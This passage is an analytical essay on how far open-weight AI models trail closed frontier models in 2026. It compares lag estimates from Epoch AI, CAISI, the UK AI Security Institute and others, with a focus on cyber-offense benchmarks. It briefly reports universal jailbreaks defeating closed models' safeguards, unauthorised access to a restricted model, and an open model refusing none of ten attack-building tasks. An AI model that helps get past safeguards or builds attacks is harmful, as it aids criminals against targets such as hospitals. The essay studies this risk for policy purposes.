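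Other defenders point out that people also misuse tested frontier models, and plenty of evidence supports this. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers. According to The Next Web, researchers at the non-profit Far.ai used hundreds of universal jailbreaks to break through the safeguards of two closed models, one from xAI and one from Google.

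The danger of closed models is mostly beside the point for either objection, because it doesn't make open models safe. It has some bearing on marginal risk, since an open model adds less to what criminals can do if they already have a closed one. But the banned accounts also show that a closed developer can act against misuse. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic was able to find and ban people who had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, partly because Claude runs under its supervision, unlike a private copy of an open model.

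The claim that open weights strengthen defence doesn't answer the objections either. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. He is talking mainly about flaws in a model that a company uses, whereas the objection is about what an attacker can do with it. Open weights do help defenders. Hugging Face turned to open models after its break-in partly because the safeguards on leading closed ones mistook its investigation for an attack. Such benefits are a reason to publish weights despite the risk, but they don't depend on the lag, and they don't reduce the risk for someone who has no defenders working for them.

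The reply that answers the delay objection is that the dangerous level of capability isn't fixed, as the objection assumes, and defenders can use the head start to raise it. In cybersecurity, an attack succeeds only if the attacker's ability exceeds the strength of the defence. Suppose an attacker needs a test score of 150 to break into a hospital, and the best open model scores 120 and gains 5 points a month. It reaches 150 in six months. If repairs raise the required score by 3 points a month, the gap shrinks by only 2 points a month and the model needs 15 months to close it. If repairs raise the required score by 5 points a month or more, the model never reaches it.

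Early figures on how fast defenders can raise that level are mixed. Organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of about 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and several had asked the company to slow down. The blogger at jyn.dev, who wants defenders to use frontier models as much as possible, thinks that installing patches is harder than writing them, because critical systems often need physical access or a carefully staged update. IAPS, a policy institute that expects these capabilities to spread beyond Anthropic and the United States, says in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that the central danger is that defenders can't keep pace with attackers.

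In biology, the capability level at which models become dangerous may hardly change during the lag. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take several years at best. If the defence takes three years and open models trail by six months, people are exposed for two and a half years. Doubling the lag to a year would still leave them exposed for two years.

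## How large the lag is, and why the estimates differ

Estimates from 2026 put the capability lag at about 2 to 10 months, and most of the independent ones fall between 4 and 8. They all use the same basic method, which is to test an open-weight model, find the closed model it matches, and count the months between the two release dates. The estimates differ because testers choose different tasks, use different criteria for a match, and don't all include the same closed models.

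### Indexes that combine many benchmarks

The average lag of four months that Epoch AI found on the ECI covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took three steps:

1. It found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. It looked back for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better.
3. It counted the days since that date.

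Epoch then averaged the results.

The estimated lag depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly". An ECI score is an estimate from a limited number of test results, so Epoch used bootstrapping to check how much it might change with a different set. It repeatedly drew new sets at random from the original results, allowing repeats, and recalculated every model's score each time. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the redraws, Epoch treated it as having caught up. This rule is generous to open models, because one that loses 94 redraws out of 100 still counts as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's original score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

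Epoch's scores for individual models show how the calculation works. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Type | Release date | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1 to 165.4 |
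| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |

K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Closed models had therefore passed its level on 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and K2.6 was five months behind. On the day K2.6 was released, the score gap was 6.1 points (157.7 − 151.6). Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap rose to 7.8 points, though the lag had grown by only three days.

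The same scores give a lag of five months at a score of 151.6 but more than eight months at 150. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and the open-weight K2.6 passed that score on 20 April 2026. Closed models improve in jumps, so a small change in the score chosen can move the lag's starting date from one closed release to the next.

The confidence intervals for individual models' scores are wide. K2.6's spans 11 points, more than Epoch's average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, and its upper end almost reaches GPT-5.5 Pro's score. Epoch can estimate the difference between two models' scores more precisely than either score alone, because the scores tend to rise and fall together when it resamples the test results. Its 90 percent confidence interval for the average gap is 7 to 11 points.

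An 8-point gap is hard to square with a lag of only four months. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the closed frontier rose by 9.4 points in about eight and a half months, or 1.1 points a month. Dividing the gap by that rate gives

8 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 7 months.

This rough check gives a result closer to Epoch's stricter estimate of six months than to its headline figure. Epoch also says its estimate may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions aren't published, and because the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

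Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a similar index, on which the lag looks shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), pairs each open model that set a new record with the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out 2.2 months earlier.

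The estimates differ partly because these lags are measured on the day each open model came out, when the lag is shortest, while Epoch's average includes the wait for a better open model. During that wait, the lag grows by a day every day. K2.6 was five months behind on its release, and without a successor it would have been more than six months behind by 28 May. The Artificial Analysis index also relies partly on public tests, such as the science questions in GPQA, on which open models do comparatively well.

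Another method measures the lag on each benchmark separately instead of combining benchmarks into one score. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures how long open models take to cross each one after a closed model has. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, this method put the lag in mid-2026 at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

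These figures need some caution because not every benchmark includes every important model, so someone has to judge whether a missing model would have crossed a threshold first. Some scores also come from the developers themselves, and several of the "private" benchmarks are only partly private. But the public and private sets share no benchmarks, and both show open models behind. The lag is longer where developers can't see the questions.

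### CAISI's statistical model

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It used the simplest form of item response theory, the method behind the ECI, in which the chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance. CAISI took the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found the abilities and difficulties that fitted them best. It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

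CAISI reports ability in points, with 400 points meaning ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of

10^((1260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6, with 999 points, about 76 percent. CAISI estimated the lag by comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with older models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

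In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for a newer model. Overall, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone, it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. The overall lag isn't strictly comparable with DeepSeek V4 Pro's, because the July report lists no results for abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

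CAISI is a US government body testing Chinese models, so it might have picked tests on which they do poorly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't select them by their results. It also gave all the models the same kind of scaffold and controlled how much text they could process. It reproduced the developer's own GPQA score for DeepSeek V4 Pro to check that it was running the model properly.

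This answers the charge of picking tests after seeing the scores, but other objections remain. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, CAISI's private test of software engineering. The equal weighting also makes abstract reasoning a fifth of the total, though only one of the nine benchmarks CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers it.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every field. DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly level with the frontier in mathematics and far behind it in hacking, so its score of 800 doesn't describe either ability very well. CAISI gives this score a 95 percent confidence interval of only ±28 points, but the interval doesn't measure how much the score would change with a different set of benchmarks. CAISI says it chose this formula because it is simple and predicts results well.

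### Tests of cyber ability

The UK AI Security Institute measured the lag with two kinds of cyber test. One consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or breaking a piece of cryptography. Each model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

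GLM-5.2 kept up at all four difficulty levels, but only eight of the 70 tasks are expert-level. The comparison is therefore better evidence about routine hacking skills than about the hardest ones.

The institute also tests models in cyber ranges. In one called "The Last Ones", a model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to carry out a 32-step attack, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

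GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this range was therefore at least seven months.

The institute treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Either failure would stop an attack that no human was guiding. The four-month lag on narrow tasks may be more relevant when a person does the planning and uses the model as an assistant.

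Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured cyber ability by how long the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate take humans. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm used 291 tasks and estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. The length of task that models could handle had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could.

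GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is the newest open model with several independent cyber results. On 16 October, Epoch AI reported that it led the open models on a cyber version of the ECI and was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Z.ai's own results showed no lag on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, where a model has to build a working attack.

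CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities, which is a possible weakness because a model may have seen the same code in training. Pogorelec describes how Irregular checked for this on another test, in which researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that has memorized the original code can compare the two versions. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, memorized code had contributed to the answer, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as confirmation of what the model had already found. Closed models do this too, so it doesn't prove that GLM-5.3's ranking is wrong, but it does make success on such tests weaker evidence that a model could find flaws in code it has never seen.

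### The estimates together

The table lists the main results in order of publication. The lag is in months.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Domain | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | General | Item response theory | 8 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Epoch AI | May | General | Daily average on the ECI | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| 17 benchmarks, compared separately | Mid-2026 | General | Time between threshold crossings | 8 to 10 on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
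| yaroslavvb | June | General | First closed model with the same index score | 2.2 (DeepSeek V4 Pro), 3.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI | July | General and cyber | Item response theory | 6 overall, 4 on cyber (GLM-5.2) |
| UK AI Security Institute | July | Cyber | Success rate on 70 narrow tasks | 4 (GLM-5.2), 5 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| UK AI Security Institute | July | Cyber | Steps completed on cyber ranges | Just under 7 (GLM-5.2), 7 or more (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
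| Epoch AI | September | Visual and spatial reasoning | Questions about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 (GLM-5.3) |

We shouldn't average these figures, since several describe the same models and they measure different abilities. Estimates of around two or three months come from indexes that rely heavily on public tests, or from developers' own results. Private benchmarks and long tasks mostly give six months or more. The longer estimates are the better guide to the lag for agents that have to work through a long task alone.

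### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro is two to eight months behind

Estimates of the lag differ more for DeepSeek V4 Pro than for any other single model, mostly because they use different benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found the model about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On its own set of benchmarks, CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The scores below are CAISI's, in percent.

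| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics problems | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |

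On the science and mathematics tests alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro looks about as good as Opus 4.6, but it was 14 to 17 points behind on the hacking challenges, the software rewriting and the abstract puzzles. Most strong models now get nearly everything right on the science and mathematics tests, so those scores can't be used to tell which model is better. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos Preview on one set of mathematics problems, but less than half as many points on ExploitBench.

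Contamination may account for some of this. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a particular public test without seeing the answers. Both raise the model's score more than its general ability, and both are less likely with private tests.

PortBench is private, and outsiders have had only limited access to the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public.

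Token limits can matter more than the lag itself. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle cyber tasks of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. That is 1.8 doublings, and at one doubling every 5.7 months it is worth

1.8 × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. A tester who gave one model the larger budget and its rival the smaller one could create or erase a lag of most of a year.

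CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute both avoid this by giving models equal budgets, but an equal budget can still favour a model that needs fewer tokens. CAISI allowed about 1 million tokens for the hacking challenges, while the institute allowed 2.5 million per attempt, and CAISI's smaller budget may have lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score. When the institute repeated its narrow tests with the full set of 96 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed models, so the larger budget doesn't seem to have changed the institute's estimate of the lag.

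The estimates also depend on how hard testers try to get the best performance from each model. The institute did no special elicitation for the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. That is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on any of those tests.

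Poor hosting can make an open model look weaker than it is. A closed model normally runs as its developer set it up, but anyone can host an open one, and some companies configure it badly or run it at lower numerical precision to save money. Owners of private benchmarks often use other hosts instead of the developer's own service to keep their questions secret, so private tests may overstate the lag in ability.

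CAISI ran the open models on rented servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores, which makes a large fault in its setup unlikely. For GLM-5.2 it used a reduced-precision version, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. The UK AI Security Institute also didn't use the developers' services for the open models, and its account doesn't describe checking its results against published scores.

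All these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model, but defenders want to know when open models will match today's best closed one. CAISI's eight months is the time from GPT-5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a day before V4 Pro, and open models will take eight months to match it only if the lag stays constant.

The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns that its results for GLM-5.2 don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in cyber ability that came with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which were among the largest it had seen. Later results for GLM-5.3 are mixed. In the ExploitBench results that Kumari reports, it came so close to Mythos Preview, released four months earlier, that the difference could easily be chance. But on Epoch's broader cyber index, GLM-5.3 was still at a level that closed models had reached in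 early 2026, if we count back from its release in August. Open models may have caught up with Mythos Preview at one kind of task well before they do so in general.

### Which closed models count as the frontier

CAISI's May comparison used only publicly available models, while its July results also included Mythos Preview, a restricted model. On ExploitBench's partial-credit score, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5, the best public model in the results, and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview raised the gap between GLM-5.2 and the top model from about 19 points to 36.

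The stronger, restricted model from April did not change how many months GLM-5.2 was behind, because closed models had already passed GLM-5.2's level on cyber tasks by February, with Opus 4.6. A restricted model lengthens the measured lag only once an open model reaches a level that the restricted model was the first to reach.

Leaving out restricted models could halve the estimated lag, judging by GLM-5.3. Its lag on ExploitBench is about four months when counted from Mythos Preview, a restricted model, in April. The public models in CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were well below Mythos Preview. Fable 5, which is public, was stronger than GLM-5.3 according to Z.ai, and yaroslavvb notes that it was already at the top of the Artificial Analysis index by 17 June. Counting only public models therefore gives a lag of about two months. The comparison is rough because the scores come from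 different testers.

Some restricted models differ from public ones mainly in refusing fewer requests. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it as a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. If it refuses less often than Sol but is no more capable, it gives approved defenders fuller use of abilities the public model already has, and doesn't advance the capability frontier.

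The true lag is longer than any of these estimates because developers have models they haven't released. Days before that announcement, OpenAI had delayed the release of Astra because it had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Outsiders seldom know how long a developer has had a model, so they can't reliably add that time to the lag. The extra months also do little for most defenders. A hospital, for example, gains nothing from a model only OpenAI can use, unless OpenAI finds the hospital's weaknesses and reports them.

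Developers of open-weight models can also delay releasing their models. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before publishing its weights. Attackers can't run a private copy until the weights are published, so a lag measured to the announcement date is slightly too short.

The capabilities an attacker can use also differ from those measured in tests. CAISI tested the capabilities of closed models with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off, but ordinary customers get the same models with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards. A criminal may therefore get more help from an open model than from a stronger closed one that blocks the request.

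## Whether the lag has narrowed since 2024

Open-weight models have gained on closed ones in coding since 2024, and probably in hacking since 2025. Broader measures of ability mostly show little change, and one shows the lag growing. The answer depends heavily on the starting date, because on some measures the lag fell from more than a year to almost nothing during 2024. It also depends on comparing results from the same method. Testers in 2026 put DeepSeek V4 Pro anywhere from two to eight months behind, so a difference of a few months between two different tests is very weak evidence that the lag has changed.

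### Where the lag stood in 2024

In late 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that open models were about a year behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. A year later, Epoch AI used the ECI to reassess the same period and rated the Llama model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama 3.1 came out. So Epoch's two methods seem to give conflicting results on whether open models were far behind in mid-2024 or had caught up.

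The ECI scores help to explain this.

| Model | Type | Release | ECI score (2025 analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Open-weight | May 2024 | 125 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | May 2024 | 128 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | June 2024 | 130 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | July 2024 | 128 |
| o1-mini | Closed | September 2024 | 137 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open-weight | December 2024 | 132 |

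The best closed models barely improved for more than a year after GPT-4. GPT-4o came out 14 months later and scored only 2 points higher. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had built its newer versions of GPT-4 to be cheaper and faster, not smarter. Open models took a long time to match GPT-4, but by then the best closed models were only slightly ahead. Llama 3.1 405B reached GPT-4's level 16 months after GPT-4 came out, but it was only 2 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference Epoch didn't count as significant.

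Seven weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and closed models were well ahead again. The gap also widened again on GPQA Diamond's science questions. In Epoch AI's tests, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56 percent, but the full version of o1 then beat the best downloadable model of its time by 20 points.

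"Narrowed" can therefore refer to the capability lag or to the score gap. The lag is much shorter than the 16 months that open models took to match GPT-4. The score gap has grown since July 2024 but has hardly changed since December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 was about 8 points behind o1. The average gap was also 8 points in early 2026.

### Evidence that the lag has narrowed

The UK AI Security Institute has the best evidence that the lag has narrowed in an ability that matters for harm. In its cyber tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind in 2026. The institute based its narrow-task results on 70 of its 96 tasks to compare new models with old ones.

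The two ranges overlap, though, and the newer one is based on only two models. The institute hasn't published detailed results from the internal tests behind the 2025 figures. The improvement is clearest on short tasks. On the long simulated attack, GLM-5.2's lag of just under seven months is within the 2025 range.

The Artificial Analysis index shows a much larger change. yaroslavvb finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. But on the ECI, DeepSeek V3 scored more than 5 points higher than Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to pass DeepSeek V3's level were o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Its lag on the ECI was therefore only three and a half months, so much of the apparent narrowing comes from a high starting point that the ECI doesn't show.

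Coding may also account for much of the apparent narrowing. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post by an AI company, measures the lag separately on 18 of Artificial Analysis's metrics. The average stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On the coding index, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most others it rose moderately. An index that weights coding heavily could therefore show open models catching up even while they fall further behind at most other tasks.

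Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

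The fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to a halving, but the fall to 6 is only 29 percent. Three eras give just two changes from which to infer a trend, and the authors chose the benchmarks and starting models with hindsight. A model that matches the first model of an era may still trail the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, it still scored lower on the same tests than GPT-5.2, which had been out for four months. Cloutier and colleagues are wary of their own scores. Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they still prefer Fable for everyday work.

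### Evidence that it hasn't

The comparison of score thresholds on 17 benchmarks shows the opposite trend. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. It has since grown on both public and private benchmarks, so a few unusual tests are less likely to explain the increase.

How much the lag has grown since then depends on whether R1 caught up. Cloutier and colleagues put R1 12.1 points behind at the start of the reasoning era, and in their tests only an updated version in May 2025 closed the gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and found that even the updated R1 fell short of o1. Three newer Chinese models only roughly matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after the release of o1-preview, no open model had matched the advance in reasoning that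 it began.

Open models therefore took 4.3 months, 8.5 months or more than 11 months to catch up with the same advance, depending on the test. If the longer figures are more accurate, the low point in January 2025 partly reflects tests that suited R1, and the lag has grown less since then than the threshold comparison suggests.

Epoch AI's ECI figures also seem to show a small increase in the lag, but it could easily be chance. Epoch reports an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and describes the four-month gap in early 2026 as slightly larger. The unrounded earlier average was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

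Epoch also changed its method between the two estimates. For 2023 to 2025 it measured the lag at each ECI level and averaged over the levels, whereas for 2026 it measured the lag on each day and averaged over the days. The second method gives much more weight to periods when the closed frontier stands still. Epoch counts GPT-4 as unmatched by any open model for about 14 months. On a daily count, the lag would have grown from nothing to at least 14 months over that period, an average of at least 7. Spread over all 34 months to October 2025, this alone contributes

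7 × 14 ÷ 34 ≈ 2.9 months

to the average. Every later lag, including the wait to match o1, would add to it. The daily method would therefore probably have given more than 3.5 months for the earlier period, and the apparent rise to four months might disappear or become a fall.

Epoch AI also compares models by country, and finds that Chinese models, which include the leading open models of 2026, have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023. The lag has varied between 4 and 14 months, so it can appear to grow or shrink depending on the start and end dates chosen. CAISI's two estimates also don't establish whether the lag has narrowed, because they cover different sets of abilities.

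### Why scores converge on easy tests

The gap in test scores can shrink even when the difference in ability stays the same. Suppose a closed model always has four times an open model's odds of solving a task. The table shows their success rates on tests of different difficulty.

| Test | Open model | Closed model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 31% | 21 points |
| Medium | 33% | 67% | 34 points |
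| Easy | 90% | 97% | 7 points |

As models improve, a test that was once moderately difficult becomes easy for both the open and the closed model, and the gap between their scores falls from 34 points to 7. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the open model has almost caught up.

On GPQA Diamond, closed models led open ones by 20 points when o1 was new, but in CAISI's 2026 results GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 6. V4 Pro scored 90 percent, so no model could have beaten it by more than 10 points. The same two models were 33 points apart on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

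Cloutier and colleagues partly avoid this problem by replacing old benchmarks in each era. Measuring the lag in months doesn't fully avoid it, because when every strong model scores above 90 percent, the results on a few questions can determine which one crosses a threshold first. The ECI handles easy tests better, since it estimates the difficulty of the tests as well as the ability of the models, but it still needs some tests that the best models can't yet pass.

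### Why open models keep up with less computing power

Leading open developers have far less computing power than their closed rivals. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of GLM) combined. In the simple model of diffusion, the lag depends on the ratio of two developers' budgets, and efficiency must double 3.3 times to make up a tenfold difference. If efficiency doubled every six months, open models would be about 20 months behind. They are much closer than that, so either efficiency doubles more often than every six months or something else is helping them.

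One explanation is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, which is much easier than discovering how to produce them independently. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens of output were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

How much ability a smaller model retains after distillation depends on the task. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 94 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97 percent. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 62 percent, compared with R1's 72 percent. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 percent on the mathematics problems but 34 percent on GPQA Diamond. Small models seem to retain narrow abilities better than broad ones, which matters if an attacker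 needs only one skill.

Ho's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. If the saving were fourfold, the effective difference in budgets would fall from 10 to 2.5. With the same six-month doubling time, the lag would fall from about 20 months to

6 × log₂(2.5) ≈ 8 months.

This only illustrates how a saving could translate into months. Ho calls the evidence patchy. One of his examples, the model Olmo 3, needed a sixth as many training tokens as rivals of its size, but its developers also made other improvements, so distillation alone doesn't explain the difference.

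Open developers also copy ideas. After OpenAI released o1, other companies produced their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power. But large developers copy from open ones too. And even a developer that learns a new method immediately still has to spend months on a training run, while the leading models keep improving. Ho doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

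As methods improve, every developer also needs less compute to train a model to a given level of capability. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train V4 Pro. It estimates nearly seven times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5, which CAISI found about equally capable. But Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to distillation rather than better algorithms or training data.

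None of this explains well why the lag would have changed since 2024. Cloutier and colleagues think rivals will always reverse-engineer a closed developer's advances eventually, with help from distillation, but they don't calculate how many months either method saves. Ho tentatively guesses that the difference in computing power has stayed about the same, and that the difference in ability therefore has too.

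Ho sees several reasons why the lag might grow. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while US export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. Closed developers can also use more of their best models to speed up their own research. Smuggling and renting chips weaken the export controls, but Ho still thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said it may be "actually widening".

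Restricted releases could make catching up harder, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within four months, even though Anthropic had shared Mythos with only selected partners. But Z.ai might have learned from Fable 5, which had been publicly available since June, or from other closed models, so this result doesn't show that the restriction failed.

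Delaying a model's release can also make the measured lag look shorter, because most estimates count from the release date. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays aren't new. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training the model. They calculate that even if Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, it released Fable only 114 days later. Longer delays therefore don't seem to explain why open models now catch up faster on Cloutier and colleagues' measure.

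The lag also depends on which companies choose to publish weights. Meta's chief executive wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Baidu moved towards open models after R1's success. A single well-funded developer could shorten or lengthen the lag by changing its policy, even if no developer's technical ability changed.

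### GLM-5.3 and when to expect an open Mythos

According to *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026), Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But strong results on benchmarks that Moonshot chose don't show that Amodei was wrong about cyber capabilities.

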